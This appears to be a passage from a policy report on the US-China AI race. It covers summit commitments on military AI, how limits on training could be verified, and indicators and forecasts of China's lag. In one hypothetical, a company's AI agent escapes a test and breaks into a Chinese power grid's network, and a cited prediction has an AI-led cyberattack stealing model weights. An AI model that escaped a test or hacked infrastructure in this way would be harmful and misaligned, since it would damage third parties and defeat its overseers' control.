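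These are different rules. An air-defence system that fires at forty incoming drones without waiting for an operator would break a rule about any military decision, but probably not a rule about major operations. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve an AI system's list of targets is involved, but can hardly check it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

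The White House doesn't seem to have published a fact sheet on the Shenzhen meeting. Its *ICYMI* (2026), released on the day of the meeting, promotes an interview Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen.

### Did the November dialogue meet?

There is no clear public evidence that the promised exchange took place. By early December, neither government seems to have announced a session, named participants or published results. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which fits the second explanation but doesn't confirm it.

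| Step | Who has stated it | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Both governments, in writing | Promised, with no confirmed November session |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | Promised, with no public definition of an incident |
| Memorandum on military crises | China's Foreign Ministry, in writing | A promise to sign |
| Comparing methods of testing models | Bessent, in a speech | An American expectation |
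| People involved in major military actions | Bessent, on television | Reported by one side |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, on television | Reported by one side and undefined |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Cooperation and conflict on the same day

The American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Unlike anything in the table, that rule is law, and companies that break it can be punished.

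At the Shenzhen summit, Trump also promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*. This was already American policy. After the Washington summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

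Xi's appeals for coordination commit China to very little, though they sound more favourable to restraint. He did not offer to limit Chinese training runs, delay a release or admit inspectors. A country that is behind also has a reason to want common rules that would slow the leader more than itself.

Bessent sees no contradiction between the two policies. In the CNBC interview, he said that American developers need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that keeping people involved in military operations is unrelated to that competition. He is right that the two are compatible, because rivals can agree not to let software start a war and still compete to build better software.

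### How could anyone check a limit?

A limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because each government would want proof that the other was obeying it. For example, they might cap each training run at 10^27 calculations, slightly above the rough minimum estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra.

#### Counting chips

If an H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about 160,000 of them could reach the limit in six months. To rule out a secret run, inspectors would therefore have to be confident that their count had not missed a group of chips that large. They are far from that confident now, because the high and low ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China differ by about eight times that number.

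Declared chips are easier to check. Suppose a government lists the serial numbers and locations of a million chips but has moved 160,000 of them to a hidden site. If inspectors choose 20 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips immediately, they have a 97 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. This method can't find chips that were never on the list. For those, inspectors would need records from the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory. There are few such factories, so tracking new chips would be easier than finding ones already made.

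#### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were being used for. Satellite images can show that a data centre is large and uses a lot of power, but not whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers.

A developer could save copies of its model at regular points during training. Inspectors would pick two consecutive copies, rerun the training between them on their own chips, and check whether the first copy turns into the second. A match would show that the developer had described that stretch of training honestly. But the inspectors would need access to the model's weights and training data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets, so the two governments would need a secure site where inspectors could run the test without taking anything away.

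Reinforcement learning makes this harder. While a model attempts practice tasks, its chips do much the same work as they would for paying customers. Developers can also improve a finished model in many small runs, as Moonshot did when it turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. A useful limit would have to cover all the computation that went into a model, including what went into the models it was built from.

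The limit would also weaken over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, as assumed earlier, after three years 10^27 calculations would achieve what 2.7 × 10^28 achieve today. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and so renegotiate it while one of them was ahead.

#### Testing models together

A limit on deployment could require developers to show, before release, that a model can't do certain things, such as break into a well-defended network without help. The governments would have to agree on the tests and on the tools and number of tokens each model may use, since more tokens can make the same model far more capable. They would also have to keep the test questions secret from developers and confirm that the model tested was the one later released.

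American officials can download and test most of the best Chinese models without asking, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but Chinese officials would need American cooperation to test Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra because they can't download them. An open-weight model would need to pass its tests before its developer published it, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A limit on releases also wouldn't cover a model that a company used only for its own research, which may be the use that matters most for the race.

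### Why an incident channel needs much less

Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and starts breaking into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers see an attack coming from American servers and can't tell whether the US government ordered it. An American official could use the channel to tell them that it was an accident, give them the addresses to block and say when the company expects to shut the agent down.

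Chinese officials could check much of this within minutes by blocking the addresses and seeing whether the attack stopped. They wouldn't need to inspect a data centre or know how many chips the United States has. The channel requires officials on duty at all hours, a way to confirm that a message is genuine, and agreement on what to report.

Warnings must be somewhat honest to be reassuring. Suppose Chinese officials initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the attack is deliberate. They expect Washington to send a warning after 80 percent of accidents, and to send a false one as cover after 20 percent of deliberate attacks. A warning then lowers the probability of a deliberate attack to 20 percent. Silence raises it to 80 percent, so a government that has set up a channel and fails to use it may look guiltier than one that never had a channel. If Chinese officials thought Washington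 would send a false warning after every deliberate attack, a warning wouldn't reassure them.

A government may also stay silent because a warning would reveal a weakness or embarrass it. If it does call, the other government may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

### Do these steps restrain the competition?

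Nothing the two governments have agreed so far lowers g, the speed of the American frontier in the catch-up model, or changes h, how fast Chinese developers advance, or k, how fast they learn from American ones. The chip rule may lower h, but Washington adopted it unilaterally.

The channel could make an accident less likely to turn into a conflict, even if the competition doesn't slow. The understanding about military decisions could help similarly if both governments confirm it. Neither should want its own software to start a war, so each has some reason to comply without inspections. That reason would weaken if commanders believed that waiting for a person's approval would lose them a battle. A rival couldn't easily detect that they had stopped waiting, because a system that waits for approval can look the same from outside as one that doesn't.

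The talks might still make restraint easier later. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit nuclear missiles. The hotline didn't slow the arms race in the meantime, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile roughly tripled. When the two countries agreed to the limits, each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, an advantage that negotiators on AI don't have.

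Regular meetings between officials could also outlast the two presidents' rapport. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact suggests an effort to make stability more durable. If officials compare how they test models, they might come to similar views of the danger, which would make it easier for each government to trust the other to hold back.

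But talks can also be used to compete. Former American officials see them as a way to learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). If Washington concluded from the talks that China was close behind, it could have a reason to speed up.

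## Which indicators would show where the competition is settling?

The best single indicator is Chinese agents' lag behind American ones on private agent tests, averaged over at least two cycles of Chinese releases. It will also be one of the slowest to show a change. Chips and training runs can show one months earlier, but estimates of them are much rougher.

### Nine things to watch

Buyers care what a finished job costs, but hardly anyone publishes that figure. Price lists and scores on a test such as Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which gives agents professional work, allow a rough estimate. On its tax tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 22 percent and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 13.4 percent. K3 also cost 50 percent more per token than Sol when it launched. If the scores are success rates and both agents use the same number of tokens per attempt, a finished tax job costs about 2.5 times as much with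 K3. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored 21.4 percent on the same tasks, so each comparison should use the Chinese model that is best at that kind of work.

| Indicator | Public source and how often it changes | Latest value | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag averaged over a full release cycle | Epoch AI's index (ECI) and the Artificial Analysis Progress Index; after most major releases | 6.6 months on ECI, July 2025 to April 2026; at most 4.4 on the Progress Index, July to October 2026 | The error in one model's score can equal three months of progress |
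| Lag on private agent tests | CAISI, UK AISI and Epoch AI; a few times a year | 6–7 months in cybersecurity, October 2026 | The tests change, and many cover only hacking |
| Best American time horizon divided by best Chinese one | METR; irregularly | No recent ratio; just under an hour for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 | METR may skip the best Chinese model |
| Time between Chinese models that shorten the lag | Developers' announcements; every few months | 99 days, from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro | A burst of minor models can look like progress |
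| Largest American training run divided by largest Chinese one | Epoch AI; irregularly | About 33, for models from 2025 | Developers rarely publish the figures |
| Huawei's chip output as a share of Nvidia's, by computing power | Epoch AI's reports on chips; irregularly | Under 4 percent in 2026 | It leaves out imported, smuggled and rented chips |
| Cost of a finished job, Chinese agent divided by American | Price lists and tests such as Surge AI's; whenever a price or model changes | About 2.5 for Kimi K3 and GPT-6.1 Sol on tax work | Agents use different numbers of tokens |
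| Days from launch to published weights for the best Chinese model | Developers' blogs and Hugging Face; with each flagship | 12, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | A developer may close a model because it is thriving or because it is short of money |
| Revenue of Z.AI, Moonshot and MiniMax as a share of Anthropic's | Company accounts and press reports; about twice a year | About 5 percent, August 2026 | Companies annualise revenue in different ways |

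The thresholds in the next table are the author's proposals, not an established standard. A value between two ranges supports none of the three outcomes.

| Indicator | Steady lag | Convergence | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lag on ECI | 5–9 months in two successive cycles | Under 3 months | Over 12 months and rising each cycle |
| Lag on private agent tests | 5–10 months | Under 4 months | Over 12 months and rising |
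| Ratio of time horizons | 3–6 | Under 2 | Over 10 |
| Time between Chinese models that shorten the lag | 3–5 months | Under 3 months, with a shorter lag at each launch | Over 6 months twice in a row |
| Ratio of largest training runs | 15–60 | Under 10 | Over 100 |
| Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's | 10–20 percent, or less if foreign chips keep arriving | Over 33 percent | Under 5 percent with foreign chips cut off |
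| Relative cost of a finished job | Chinese agents cheaper for routine work only | Chinese agents cheaper for hard work too | American agents cheaper for both |
| Days to published weights | Under 60 | Longer, while Chinese prices rise towards American ones | Longer, while developers struggle to raise money |
| Relative revenue | 3–10 percent | Over 25 percent | Under 2 percent |

The time-horizon thresholds come from converting the lag in months into task length, using the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found. The best public models reach 27 hours and Chinese agents trail them by five to nine months, so the best Chinese agent should reach roughly five to ten hours today.

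Someone would have to run that test, which takes a lot of work. METR runs a model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all, which usually takes at least one or two weeks. For an open-weight model, it also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of the private tasks. In the six months after adding Kimi K2 Thinking, METR added eight American models to its list and no Chinese ones.

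The range for training runs allows the current ratio to roughly halve or double, which would change the lag by about 3.6 months under the earlier rule of thumb. But the current ratio of 33 is uncertain. It compares xAI's Grok 4 with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25 calculations), and Epoch AI labels its estimates for both speculative. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which scored higher than Grok 4, is only 6.6 × 10^25, and using it instead would lower the ratio to about four. A change in the ratio over several years would be a better indicator than its size in any one year.

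One indicator is how much AI computing power Huawei produces compared with Nvidia. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If China could no longer buy or rent foreign chips, Huawei would have to produce very roughly a seventh as much as Nvidia to keep that ratio from growing. It currently produces less than a twenty-fifth, which points to a widening gap if foreign supply stops. If that supply continues, the comparison is a weak indicator.

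A Chinese model should count as having overtaken its American rivals only if it leads on both ECI and private agent tests, and still leads after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released their next flagship. The sign of an agreed restraint would be a published numerical limit with a procedure for inspections.

### Chips move first and market shares last

A developer needs chips to train a model, a finished model before anyone can score it, and usually a good score before customers switch. The American rule on renting chips offers a chance to watch this sequence, because data centres that already serve Chinese developers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If many don't get one, reports of cancelled contracts should appear within weeks, and the training runs that Chinese developers start that spring would be smaller.

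Scores would take longer to change. In Interconnects, Lambert expects funding trouble to take three to nine months to have an effect. If losing chips takes as long, the first weaker or later models would appear between mid-May and mid-November 2027. A strong Chinese release in March would be almost no evidence about the rule's effect, because its developer would have done most of the training beforehand. Customers with working agents would take longer still to change suppliers, and the revenue might not appear in company accounts until 2028.

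Prices and openness don't have a fixed place in this order, because a company can cut its prices or withhold its model weights in a day for reasons unrelated to its research.

The number of new Chinese models is a poor early indicator. *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China's AI Push With 16 New Models* (Ishtiaque, 2026) lists 16 releases by Chinese developers in September 2026. Yet the best open-weight score on the Artificial Analysis index rose by only about two points between Kimi K3 in July and just before K3.1 Pro launched in October.

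The lag of open-weight models may also become a less reliable measure of how far China is behind. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in early December 2026, almost twice as far as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Amazon or another American company took the lead among open models, the open-weight lag could shrink while China's grew. Lambert expects American open models to start regaining users in early 2027, though they could do so without being better than Chinese ones.

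### How long would a slowdown take to confirm?

Suppose each Chinese flagship is two months behind at launch, and the interval between flagships doubles from six months to 12. The slowdown wouldn't be visible for the first six months, because the lag would grow from two months to eight, just as it did after earlier launches.

| Months since the last launch | Lag if launches stay six months apart | Lag if the interval doubles | Average lag over the past 12 months if the interval doubles |
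|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 8, then 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 8, then 2 | 14, then 2 | 8 |

By the ninth month the launch is three months late. The delay could still come from a single mishap, such as DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's chips. Suppose that even at the old pace one release in five is at least three months late, and that before the delay there was a 50 percent chance that the interval between releases had doubled for good. The late launch raises that probability to 83 percent. If the delayed flagship comes out in month 12 and its successor is also three months late, the probability reaches 96 percent in month 21.

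So it takes about nine months of data to suspect a lasting change and 21 months to be fairly sure of one. Counting from K3.1 Pro's launch on 23 October 2026, that means late July 2027 and late July 2028. Another reason to wait for the second cycle is that the average lag rises by only three months, about as much as the error in one model's score.

Smaller upgrades can reveal a slowdown sooner. Moonshot has recently released a better model about every 88 days. If that interval doubled, the same calculation would give reason to suspect a slowdown after 132 days, in early March 2027, and fairly strong evidence of one by late August. But if another Chinese developer released a better model in the meantime, China's lag might hardly change even though Moonshot had slowed down.

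Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't be divergence, unless each new model was also further behind at launch or the intervals kept getting longer.

### How earlier forecasts did

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a straight line in mid-2026 through the shrinking lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't take the date very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the apparent progress came from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to a month or two. The lag had grown on most of the other benchmarks.

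Raschka measured the lag on 3 December and found it was 93 days. The flat line had been more accurate than the falling one, since the lag averaged at most 4.4 months between the launches of K3 and K3.1 Pro. This is a reason to be wary of scaling01's trend line, which projects that Chinese models will take the lead on the same index in late 2027.

State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicted that a Chinese developer would top a major general leaderboard, such as LMArena or the Artificial Analysis index. No Chinese model had led the Artificial Analysis index by early December 2026. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat every other model on WebDev Arena, a ranking of how well models make web pages, but wins on narrow tasks don't count toward the prediction.

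In *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), the forecasting site Metaculus asked its users how long a Chinese developer would take to match a Western training run of 10^26 calculations. The median of 14 forecasts was 11.6 months. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 had passed 10^26 by February 2025, which would put the Chinese run around February 2026. Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, used less than a sixth of that computation. The question remains unresolved and may be hard to settle because developers disclose little about their training runs.

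Forecasts of AI progress in general have a longer record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
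|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The main exception was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a site that tracks AI predictions, gives a possible example in an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

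Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were also fairly close on two tests of computer use and software repair. A year was apparently short enough for most of the forecasts to hold up. But forecasters underestimated agents' progress in cybersecurity, expecting 62 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where models reached 82 percent.

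These forecasts are about the speed of the frontier, so they don't show that the lag will be longer than people expect. If Chinese progress beats expectations by as much as American progress does, the lag stays the same. But people forecasting the lag could easily repeat one of Todd's mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often predicted a pace halfway between the old one and the new one, which turned out too slow. Someone who expects a seven-month lag because that has been the average since 2023 is similarly averaging the longer early lags with the shorter ones since 2025.

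### What forecasters expect now

Most of the betting is on which company will be in first place. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports that traders on Polymarket, a market for contracts on future events, gave Google a 70 percent chance of having October's best model, Anthropic 23 percent and Meta 3.5 percent. That left about 3 percent for everyone else, including OpenAI and every Chinese company. Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* is more relevant, and it stood at 8 percent in May 2026. It pays out only if a Chinese model is alone at the top of LMArena, and people had put only a few thousand dollars into it.

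Traders on Kalshi, a similar exchange, were at least as doubtful that a Chinese company would lead in coding. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a contract on which company will lead LiveBench's coding ranking on 31 December. In late August, Anthropic's contract was priced at close to 60 cents on the dollar, and nobody was bidding for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu. A panel of eight experts gave the companies that Kalshi hadn't listed a combined 9.5 percent chance of leading. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was then ninth in the ranking. A version adapted by Abacus.AI, an American company, was fifth, which shows that American developers can build on Chinese weights too.

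The odds of a Chinese lead could be low whether China is one month or two years behind, so these markets can't show whether the gap is closing or widening. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) is a better indicator because forecasters estimate the size of the American lead on several benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The question closes on 28 February and had attracted only 11 forecasters, too few to rely on heavily.

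Chip indicators should change earlier than scores. Another Metaculus question, *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), asks whether a Chinese company will have trained a frontier model mainly on Chinese chips before 2027. In October 2024, 27 forecasters put the chance at 71 percent. The answer may depend on whether Meituan's trillion-parameter model counts as frontier, and even a yes wouldn't show that China can make enough of those chips.

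Theft of model weights could upset all of these forecasts. One of the nine predictions in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model. If a Chinese developer obtained those weights, it would immediately have a frontier agent, but the public lag wouldn't change until the developer released something built from them.
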